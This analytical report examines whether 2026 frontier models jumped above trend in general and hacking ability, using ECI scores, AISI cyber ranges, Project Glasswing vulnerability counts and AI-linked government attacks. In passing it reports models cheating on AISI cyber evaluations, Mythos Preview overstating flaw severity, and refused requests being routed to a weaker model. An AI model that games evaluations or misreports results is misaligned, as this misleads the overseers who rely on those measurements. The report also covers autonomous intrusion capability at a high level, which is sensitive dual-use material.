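This account of the past is similar to Epoch AI's, which also treats reasoning as a separate advance. The accompanying forecast has been less accurate. It stayed close to METR's original seven-month doubling until July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 162 minutes in November 2025, so at that pace the horizon would have reached about five and a half hours by July. METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February and at least 16 for Mythos Preview. Some of the difference comes from the new tasks,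 which raised GPT-5's horizon from 137 to 214 minutes. Reducing Mythos Preview's result by the same proportion still gives about ten hours, almost twice the July projection and three months ahead of it.

METR's tasks are too short to show whether a plateau followed in the second half of 2026. The ECI is a better guide, because it would also flatten if the time horizon stopped growing. The record ECI score rose from 162.5 in June to 166 in September, which is roughly the usual rate. Even if one of those points came from re-estimating the index, general ability was still rising. But three months is too short to rule out a gradual slowdown.

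The broader claim, that exponential growth depends on repeated breakthroughs, is harder to test because its supporters can say that another breakthrough occurred whenever growth continues. For a fair test, they would need to specify in advance what counts as a breakthrough.

### Where Mythos Preview fell

Epoch AI's September 2026 list does not include Mythos Preview, so the direct evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the index. Anthropic placed the model well above its earlier trend, but the score is very uncertain. According to an online note titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version uses about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

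Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI progress, argued that Mythos Preview was not far off trend. He and Anthropic could both be right, because a model can be far above its company's trend and still close to the industry-wide trend.

Anthropic publicly released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 with a score of 157.7, almost four points below Epoch AI's trend line. Twelve days later, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, a gain of nearly five points, or about four months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. Fable 5 was still only half a point above the line and less than a point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. The jump was large for Anthropic's public models, but most of it was catching up with OpenAI.

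Fable and Mythos are versions of the same underlying model, so we can use Fable 5's score to roughly estimate Mythos Preview's. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview were about equally far above Anthropic's old trend. That trend rose by roughly two points in the two months between them, so Mythos Preview was about two points weaker than Mythos 5. Subtracting two points from Fable 5's score gives about 160 for Mythos Preview, close to the 159.5 on Epoch AI's line for early April.

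This estimate mixes two indexes, and Fable 5's safeguards may have lowered its score. The estimate still supports Marcus's view of general ability. On cyber tests, however, Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead.

### What consumers see

The number of people using an AI product tends to rise gradually even if its capability jumps, because people need time to try a new tool and change how they work. Businesses may also have to agree contracts and train staff. A price cut can increase use even if the model doesn't improve. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, it cost 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Higher use alone would therefore not show that it was more capable.

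A more capable model can also be frustrating to use. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wants, and reports that most feedback was negative. That feedback doesn't come from a representative survey, but there is also some evidence from real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

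Restricting access to the most capable models widens the gap between what AI can do and what the public sees it do. From April 2026, only selected organisations had Mythos Preview. Ordinary Claude users had Opus 4.7 and then Opus 4.8, both well below the frontier, until Fable 5 arrived in June, so they got a large gain in general ability two months late and all at once.

The gap in hacking skills did not close in the same way. Hindustan Times reports that the public can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos. When Fable 5 refuses a request, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when evaluators accepted these substitute answers, but dropped significantly when they counted refusals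 as failures or measured the two models separately. The same underlying model can therefore look like a leap or a modest upgrade, depending on how testers treat its refusals.

Users of Claude Opus 5, which followed in July, can scan source code for vulnerabilities, but requests to write exploits go to a fallback model, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The public can therefore see some of the improvement in vulnerability discovery, which both defenders and attackers use, but much less of the improvement in exploit development.

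OpenAI's releases show a similar split between cyber and general capability. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "a significant jump in cyber capabilities", but the model was less than a point above Epoch AI's line for general capability. OpenAI measured that jump without the safeguards that block advanced hacking requests in the public version. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in November 2026 the company also limited a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers.

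A public product line can therefore look smoother than the frontier behind it. For example, a company's best models might score 40, 45, 70 and 75 on a hacking test. If the public versions of the last two redirect hacking requests to the second model, users see 40, 45, 45 and 45. They would see the 30-point gain only if the company lifted its restrictions or a rival released a similar model without them. The gain would then seem sudden, even if the frontier had passed that level long before.

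## How far above trend did the 2026 models land on cyber tests?

Claude Mythos Preview was probably close to the industry-wide trend in general ability but well above it in hacking. How far above depends on the test. Its lead was about seven months on Epoch AI's cyber index, but AISI's time horizon is consistent with a much larger one. On AISI's simulated networks, it finished an attack that no earlier model had finished, and by December 2026 two OpenAI models had completed a much harder one.

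### AISI's cyber time horizon

For its 80% time horizon, AISI gives models self-contained tasks in which they must find a weakness in a target system and exploit it. Some tasks involve websites, and others involve reverse engineering, which means working out how a program behaves without its source code. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date.

AISI's estimate of the horizon's doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. The horizon grows almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Part of the change may be noise, because AISI fitted its curves to only a few models, and the earlier curve to even fewer.

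Lyptus Research's estimate of 5.7 months falls between the two. Over a year, the horizon would double 2.1 times at Lyptus's pace and 2.6 times at AISI's February pace. Raising the token budget in Lyptus's tests made a larger difference than this gap of about half a doubling, so the choice of budget can matter more than the choice between these trends.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both of AISI's trends, even though AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task held them back. With that limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Without it, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt. Recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so the limit probably understates their lead. But AISI can't remove the limit, because the models would then succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

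Even with the cap, the newest values have no firm upper limit. Testers can find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80% only if they have tasks long enough for the model to start failing. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so its results on them would be the same whether its true horizon was ten hours or a hundred.

An eight-hour horizon in April 2026 would be roughly 17 months ahead of trend, if Claude Sonnet 4.5 was on the trend line. That model, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes, which would grow to about 40 minutes by April 2026 if it doubled every 4.7 months. Eight hours is twelve times as long, or 3.6 more doublings. However, six tasks can't establish an eight-hour horizon, because a model that could solve only 61% of such tasks would still have about one chance in twenty of solving all six.

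The task lengths are uncertain too. AISI has few human timings for the six longest tasks, and other experts might have been faster or slower. A model may also complete a task without using the skill the task is meant to test. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. These problems make the size of the lead uncertain, but they could only have created the lead if they affected the two new models much more than earlier ones.

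For comparison, AISI calculated that METR's 80% time horizon on software tasks had been doubling every 4.2 months if Mythos Preview is excluded and every 4.0 months if it is included. One extra model can't change such an estimate much, but the small difference gives no sign of a similar break in software engineering.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI's cyber index, the Cyber-ECI, depends less on any single set of tasks. Epoch AI extended the straight-line trend since early 2025 and compared new models with it. It found that the version of Mythos Preview that selected organisations received in April was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

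An index score can't sensibly double, but dividing each lead in months by a doubling time for task length shows roughly how many doublings the lead would represent in the length of task a model can finish.

| Doubling time | Mythos Preview's lead, in doublings | GPT-5.5's lead, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 0.9 (0.4 to 1.6) | 0.4 (0.1 to 0.6) |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus) | 1.2 (0.5 to 2.3) | 0.5 (0.2 to 0.9) |
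| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 1.5 (0.6 to 2.8) | 0.6 (0.2 to 1.1) |

At AISI's February pace, Mythos Preview would handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as the trend predicted, and GPT-5.5 would handle tasks about 1.6 times as long. This assumes that the index and the time horizon rise together, which Epoch AI has shown only for general ability.

By this measure, Mythos Preview made a clear but not enormous jump. Even the top of its interval, 13 months, is below the 17 months in the rough calculation from AISI's tasks. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the 17-month figure assumes an eight-hour horizon that AISI's six tasks can't confirm.

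The index isn't fully independent of AISI's work either, because it includes AISI's ranges and capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from AISI's ranges, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SCONE-Bench. ExploitGym contains 898 flaws in browsers, operating systems and other programs. SCONE-Bench contains 405 smart contracts (programs that hold or move cryptocurrency) that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025.

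Epoch AI also had to estimate the maximum possible score on some tests. ExploitGym's creators think that 60% to 70% of its flaws allow the kind of attack the test asks for, so Epoch AI set the maximum at 65%. It found that any maximum of at least 50% gave similar results. Some scores come from published charts instead of exact figures, which adds a little noise.

A more important limit is that most of the tests measure exploit development, and only one, from Microsoft, focuses on defence. So Epoch AI has good evidence of a jump in models' ability to write exploits, but its index can't show that their defensive skills rose by the same amount.

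### Why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked equal

Many people concluded in spring 2026 that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos were equally good at hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported AISI's finding that they had reached a similar level. Each had finished three out of ten runs of The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack.

That comparison was fair for the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that AISI had tested. The newer checkpoint finished six runs out of ten, but ten runs are too few to measure the difference well. If two models had the same chance of finishing a run and finished nine in total, their scores would be at least as far apart as three and six more than a third of the time. The case for a gap between the newer checkpoint and GPT-5.5 therefore also depends on harder tests.

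Many of the tests first used to compare the models were too easy to reveal a gap. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on CyberGym and on Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which came out later, were hard enough to show a large gap in exploit development. So the two models could look equal in April and clearly different in June without either changing, because evaluators had harder tests and more of them were using the released version of Mythos Preview.

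### Steps completed and attacks finished

The Last Ones is a 32-step cyber test that starts with searching a network and ends with controlling all of it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Claude Opus 4.6, the best earlier model, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished in three of its ten runs.

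Progress looks more sudden when measured by finished attacks than by completed steps. Suppose every step is equally hard and the first failure ends a run. Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps, would then get about 95% of steps right and finish 22% of its runs, or about two in ten. Mythos Preview, which averaged 22 steps, would get almost 98% right and finish 46%, or between four and five in ten. AISI saw Opus 4.6 finish none and Mythos Preview finish three.

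Both results are lower than predicted, perhaps because a few late steps are much harder than the rest. But the increase is about what six extra steps should produce, so a separate jump in skill isn't needed to explain the first finished attacks. With so few runs, luck could also have exaggerated the difference between the models. If both had the same chance of finishing, Mythos Preview would still get all three completions about one time in ten.

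But threshold effects can't explain everything. Epoch AI scores AISI's ranges by the average number of steps completed, not by finished attacks, and still found a big jump. The gain of six steps in the two months after Opus 4.6 came out was therefore part of the real advance.

Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, includes the kind of equipment that runs industrial processes. The early checkpoint failed to finish it, but AISI noted that it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint finished the range in three of ten runs, and no other model had finished it at all. Epoch AI couldn't include this result in its index because AISI hadn't given the average number of steps, so the index may slightly understate Mythos Preview's lead.

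Both ranges are easier than a well-run real network, partly because the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. AISI also expected better results with a larger token budget.

### Zero Energy

AISI announced on 1 December 2026 that two models had beaten a much harder range called Zero Energy, which represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the network has separate sections for office work, administration and research, and automated software that detects and blocks malicious activity.

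The designers of The Last Ones planted a sequence of weaknesses for a model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the new range has no such planted sequence. AISI told each model to gain administrator access to the research section and gave it no hints.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
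| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short. The widely reported time of just over five hours comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. Its typical run took three times as long and used 73 million tokens.

These results are much less likely to be luck than those on The Last Ones. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 78%, it would solve all twelve runs only about one time in twenty. The test is less informative about how much the models improved, because a count of solved runs leaves out partial progress. GPT-5.6 Sol might have been one step short in every run or barely started.

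A mistake in the network's setup made the test easier than AISI had planned, because it let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The models still had no login credentials, but AISI accepts that they started from "assumed compromise", as quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The result is therefore evidence about what the models can do inside a network, not about whether they can get into one. The mistake can't easily explain the difference between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

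Other parts of the setup helped the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking requests. No human or AI security team watched for intrusions or responded to them. One of Windows' security features was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, so they were out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Even so, the NCSC thinks the network may be more secure than those of many real companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

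On the other hand, better agent software, a larger budget or help from a human expert could have improved the results. The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as calling them "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for this simulated network, but the models might do worse against a defended one, where a security team could notice and stop an attack that takes 15 hours.

The models also formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges. This may be a sign of greater skill, but part of it may also reflect the test, because models need less original research when designers have already put a workable route into the network.

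### What AISI had forecast

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, solved it in every completed run. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the tests the first time staff used them, Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

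Other AISI forecasts also proved too low. The Romanian news report *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* (cursdeguvernare.ro) relays the institute's statement that cyber capability had exceeded its forecasts even though AISI kept raising them throughout the year. Repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence than one surprise, because AISI should have had to lower some of its forecasts if they had been unbiased.

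The errors still don't show how far the models were above a measured trend. AISI had no earlier scores on Zero Energy to extend, so its forecast also depended on a judgement about how hard the range was. The staff might have predicted the models' skill correctly but overestimated how well the network would resist them. The setup mistake made the range easier than they intended.

Zero Energy can't be placed on the time-horizon curve without knowing how long it would take a human expert. GPT-6 Astra came out five months after Mythos Preview, and at AISI's February pace the horizon should have doubled once in that time. Mythos Preview sometimes finished a 20-hour attack, so a model that kept to that pace from Mythos Preview's level should sometimes finish a 40-hour one. If Zero Energy would take an expert 160 hours, GPT-6 Astra would be two doublings beyond that, or about nine months further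 ahead. The gap would be larger still after accounting for reliability, because GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the early Mythos Preview succeeded in only three in ten.

### The same OpenAI models on graded tests

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, compared GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on tasks of varying difficulty. This helps to show what happened between the model that never solved Zero Energy and the one that always did. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

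| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware, while CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack, including planning and recovering from mistakes. GPT-6 Astra roughly doubled its predecessor's score on most of the tests and more than quadrupled it on the easy tasks. These gains are large but much less abrupt than a change from no solved runs to all of them. Zero Energy is probably at a level of difficulty where a model like GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always fails and one like GPT-6 Astra nearly always succeeds.

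The newer model's results on the elite tasks show that it still had limits. The difficulty labels may not match what is difficult for AI, since both models did slightly better on "hard" tasks than on "medium" ones.

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes an earlier sudden change. In Irregular's private tests, success on easy and medium tasks rose steadily over the eighteen months to late 2025. Success on hard tasks stayed near zero until mid-2025, then reached about 60% within months. Scores on the public Cybench test mostly stayed below 25% until late 2024 and reached 82% by November 2025.

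These earlier rises look partly like threshold effects. When skill improves steadily, models master easy tasks first, and their scores on hard tasks start to rise later. A chart of the hard tasks would therefore make 2025 look like a jump even if skill had risen much more smoothly. Irregular also used different agent software at different times, and it attributes the rises to better software and training data as well as better reasoning. The rises still show that Mythos Preview did not follow a long period of slow progress in hacking.

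### One jump, several, or a steeper slope?

A one-off result is the easiest explanation to rule out, because two companies released models above the old trend in the same month and later models stayed above it. In June, Claude Mythos 5 scored modestly higher than Mythos Preview, and in September, GPT-6 Astra made another large gain.

A single permanent jump in April fits the results up to June fairly well. Mythos 5 was only a little better than a model two months older, as we would expect if progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. AISI called the results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 "recent jumps".

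The September results fit a single jump less well. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that different developers' scores on CyScenarioBench were comparable. The record rose from 29.2% with Mythos Preview to 36.7% with Mythos 5, or about 4 percentage points a month, and then to 59% with GPT-6 Astra, or about 8 points a month. Scores rise more easily near the middle of a test's range than near the bottom, but after correcting for this with the S-shaped formula, the later rate is still nearly twice the earlier one.

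Three scores from two companies are weak evidence, and differences in training budgets could produce the same pattern. Zero Energy supports the idea that progress continued to exceed expectations, but it is all-or-nothing, so it can't show the rate of progress. April and September may each have brought a jump, with ordinary progress in between, and there are too few results to distinguish that from a steeper slope.

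Progress has probably become faster, with gains arriving in uneven steps. AISI had already shortened its estimated doubling time before it tested Mythos Preview, and the gains since then have come from more than one company. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported around the end of November that, according to AISI, the strongest models released since February were improving even faster than its estimate for that month. This conclusion is tentative because the time-horizon tasks can no longer measure how much faster. The evidence for a jump in exploit development in April 2026 is considerably stronger than that for any particular new rate of improvement.

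It is also unclear why hacking ability rose further above trend than general ability. The Decoder reports that AISI increasingly sees hacking skills as a by-product of general gains in programming and in working independently, not the result of specific training. That would explain why several companies reached them at about the same time. It doesn't by itself explain why Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend in Epoch AI's cyber index while its estimated general ability was close to trend. A threshold effect could produce such a gap on all-or-nothing tests, and extra training in exploit development could produce it on tests with partial credit too.

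AISI's next version of Zero Energy will isolate parts of the network better and test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. If new models solve every run again, time and cost can still distinguish them. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded on every completed run, but the median time fell by almost two-thirds with GPT-6.2 Astra. The median cost fell by 61%, far more than the 20% cut in OpenAI's price per token.

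## Did the advance show in real software and real attacks?

If AI's hacking ability jumped in April 2026, defenders should have found more software flaws, and attackers should eventually have broken into more systems. Defenders reported far more flaws within weeks, but there is much less evidence that successful attacks increased.

### What defenders found

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Mythos Preview defensively, to find and repair flaws in their own code and in open-source programs. Anthropic's launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use.

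The model's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. The model also found a flaw in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. But Anthropic chose these examples, so they can't show how often the model succeeds.

Epoch AI looked for a broader effect in CVEs, the standard public records of software vulnerabilities. It counted those rated high or critical at 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected the count to keep growing, because flaws often become public some time after they are discovered.

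Later figures from the project are much larger but harder to check. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total were of high or critical severity. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because the data come from a limited survey. Only 33 organisations answered it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. If the organisations with the most to report were the most likely to answer, multiplying by five would exaggerate the total.

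A count by the vulnerability researcher Patrick Garrity is far lower. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic with 442 of the 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 up to early November, or about 0.5%. The counts differ partly because Epoch AI included every serious CVE at its 21 organisations, whoever or whatever found it, while Garrity included only those he could attribute to Anthropic. He would probably miss a flaw that a partner found with Mythos Preview and published under its own name. A company may also fix its internal systems without publishing a CVE. Epoch AI's count probably overstates the model's contribution, and Garrity's probably understates it.

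### More skill or more searching?

The number of flaws that defenders find depends on how hard they look:

> flaws found = money spent on searching × flaws found per dollar

Without the 21 organisations' spending figures, we can't tell how much of the 3.6-fold rise in serious CVEs came from a better model and how much from more spending on the search. The number found per dollar would have risen 3.6-fold if spending had stayed the same, but only 20% if it had tripled by May.

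Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) puts the cost of finding a flaw worth acting on at a few thousand dollars. At $4,000 each, the $100 million in credits alone would pay for finding 25,000. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* reports that another 150 organisations joined, and in August TNW (2026) reported a further $35 million in credits for open-source security. Because the search kept growing, later rises in the count would have the same two possible causes.

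Firefox offers one of the better comparisons between models. In a May progress report with the same title as the launch statement, Anthropic says that Mozilla's trial of Mythos Preview on Firefox 150 uncovered 271 vulnerabilities, all of which Mozilla repaired. With Claude Opus 4.6, Mozilla had found less than a tenth as many in Firefox 148. The result is more impressive because the older model went first and so should have had the easier flaws to find. But Mozilla may have searched much harder the second time. Mozilla considered the new model as good as elite security researchers, though it saw no entirely new classes of vulnerability.

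Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. It also said the model could combine several minor bugs into a serious attack, which helped the company decide which minor bugs to fix. The total shows that Mythos Preview was useful to Cloudflare, but not how much better it was than older models, because there is no matching figure for any of them.

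By contrast, Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability, of low severity, in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the tools he already had. Curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, and other AI scanners had reportedly searched it already. Epoch AI takes the result as a sign that earlier AI was already very good at finding vulnerabilities. The result could also mean that few flaws were left for any tool to find.

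AISLE, a startup that sells AI security tools, claims that even some small open models, which anyone can download and run, can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. But recognising a flaw that someone has pointed out is much easier than finding it in a whole codebase. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of them flawed, and a model flags the flawed function 90% of the time but also flags 5% of the sound ones. The model looks excellent when it is shown only the flawed function, but when it searches the whole program it raises about 500 false alarms, which someone must check to find the one real flaw. Some flaws also arise only from the way distant parts of a program interact, and a model given a short extract of the relevant parts doesn't have to work out which parts matter.

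Better exploit development can improve discovery by reducing the number of false alarms people have to check, because a working exploit shows that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this explains part of Mythos Preview's practical advantage. A weak model with a good automatic check might achieve something similar, especially if many defenders ran it in parallel, so AISLE's claim is worth testing properly on whole programs.

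Anthropic accepts that weaker models find many flaws. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model available to the public, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for them. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier goes further and denies that Mythos is better at finding vulnerabilities than other models. He also objects that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to judge. Anthropic says it does this because publishing a flaw before users have installed the patch would help attackers.

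Several of these sources have a commercial interest in what they report. AISLE benefits if customers think they don't need Mythos. Palo Alto Networks, which said AI had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, is a Glasswing partner and sells security products. Anthropic charges for Mythos Preview once the free credits run out, and VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

A jump in AI's ability to find software flaws remains unproven without a direct test. Such a test would give Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and a small open model the same budget to search the same programs, none of which AI had searched before. Reviewers who didn't know which model wrote each report would count the real flaws.

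### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic publishes a running tally from its own scans of open-source software. The table combines the May figures from Help Net Security with later figures from VulnCheck.

| | Late May | Early September | Early November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 | 217 |
| Share of reviewed findings that proved real, according to Anthropic | 90.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% |

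Garrity calls this a staggering failure because fixes had nearly stopped while candidates kept accumulating. The tally covers only Anthropic's own scanning and omits its partners' work, according to the company's *About this dashboard* (2026), although Poireault (2026) treats it as the result of the whole project in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. For the partners' work, Punto Informatico reports over 9,300 patches, only about 7% of the number of vulnerabilities reported.

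A candidate is also only an unchecked suspicion, so the rate of 217 fixes out of 37,966 candidates (0.6%) is misleadingly low. By November, Anthropic's public ledger listed about 5,300 findings, excluding those withdrawn or marked as duplicates. Anthropic had already reported most of them to maintainers, who had fixed about 4%. That is still very low, though the ledger probably misses some repairs because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

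In May Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. The number of fixes roughly doubled by September, but only 15 more followed in the next two months. The main obstacle is a shortage of people to check reports and write patches. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked Anthropic to slow down. Poireault reports that Anthropic said in October it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws.

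The high share of real flaws among reviewed findings may not apply to the rest. Echo, a software supply chain company that compiled the May figures, notes that the reviewed findings were probably not a random sample. Anthropic also counts duplicates, and flaws that maintainers choose not to fix, as real. The share of real flaws was again much lower than average for curl. Anthropic sent the project 45 reports, and of the first 34, it rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity and had nine still to assess. Carefully audited code has fewer real flaws to find, so even an accurate model will raise more false alarms for each one.

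Mythos Preview also tended to exaggerate how serious flaws were. Of 27 published CVEs from the scan, it had overrated 13 and underrated one. Only one of the eight flaws it rated "critical" kept that rating. It reported that another flaw would let an attacker control other users' tasks, but the maintainers rated it low because the attacker would already need a privileged internal password. When there are more reports than people can handle, maintainers who trusted these ratings would fix the wrong flaws first.

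### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported on 22 September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords.

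VulnCheck adds that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic. That weakens the claim that Anthropic's scanning uncovered flaws attackers badly wanted. It is little evidence on whether AI helps attackers, because they don't report the flaws they find. A low number can also be a sign of success if defenders patch flaws before anyone exploits them.

In October and November, several governments reported attacks that they thought involved AI. The table draws on Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) and on Infokava's *AI-enabled hackers hit Canada's government networks, breaching export permit system*, which relays Associated Press reporting on the European attack.

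| Target | What happened | What officials said about AI |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Detected an attack on 22 October and shut down several applications, most of them until 19 November | Called it "an AI generated cyber campaign" |
| UK Department for Work and Pensions | Services went offline in late November | The prime minister said AI tools had enabled the attack |
| Government of Canada | Found intruders' activity over several weeks and a breach of its export-permit system, which it restored on 28 November | Said the activity "appears to be" the work of attackers using AI-enabled tools |

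Italy and Switzerland also warned of autonomous AI attacks on organisations in critical sectors. Two other incidents from the same weeks are weaker evidence, because Help Net Security reports no official claim that AI was involved. The US Financial Crimes Enforcement Network took some systems offline after an intrusion, and a Czech agency did the same with its citizens' portal and electronic ID service.

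There is good evidence that attacks disrupted government services, and officials in three places blamed AI at least in part, but they have given the public little evidence of how much the AI did. The Jakarta Post describes the three attacks as separate. Canadian authorities have not linked the attack on Canada to the other two, identified the attackers, or said whether they stole anything.

The attacks also don't show that the leap in the best models had reached attackers, and could instead reflect older capability spreading to more people. The EU's cybersecurity service reportedly detected ARTEX, an open-source program that uses a language model to carry out attacks largely by itself. Microsoft has since linked it to hackers associated with China and North Korea. A program like this might work well enough with an older or weaker model, particularly against systems with known flaws. Canada's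 Cyber Centre said many of the techniques and vulnerabilities were well known, and that AI helped attackers find and use them more quickly.

The NCSC also expects AI to increase the number of attacks mainly by making familiar methods faster. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* quotes its chief executive, Richard Horne, on a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. Horne bases this on AI's ability to find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale, and he does not think it has created new ways to attack. He gives no number, so later statistics can't clearly confirm or refute his warning.

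### Why harm can come later

Attackers need access to a capable model, and developers limit who can use their best models for hacking. GPT-5.5's release caused no cyber catastrophe, but this doesn't show how much damage the model could do without safeguards. A criminal group may have to wait until someone releases a similar open model, steals a restricted one or finds a way around the safeguards. Attacks could therefore rise after a release that advances the frontier very little.

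Breaking in is also only part of a crime. A ransomware gang has to avoid detection, choose a victim who can pay, find data worth locking up, negotiate and move the money. A model that writes better exploits helps with the break-in, but it may not raise the gang's income much until the other steps get easier too. State spies may also gain little, because they already have skilled staff and may prefer a few quiet intrusions to thousands of noisy ones.

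Some harm may already have happened without anyone noticing. Victims can take months to find an intruder, and even then they may not be able to tell whether a person or a model issued the commands. Attack statistics therefore lag behind the harm, and a month with few recorded attacks may later turn out to have had more.

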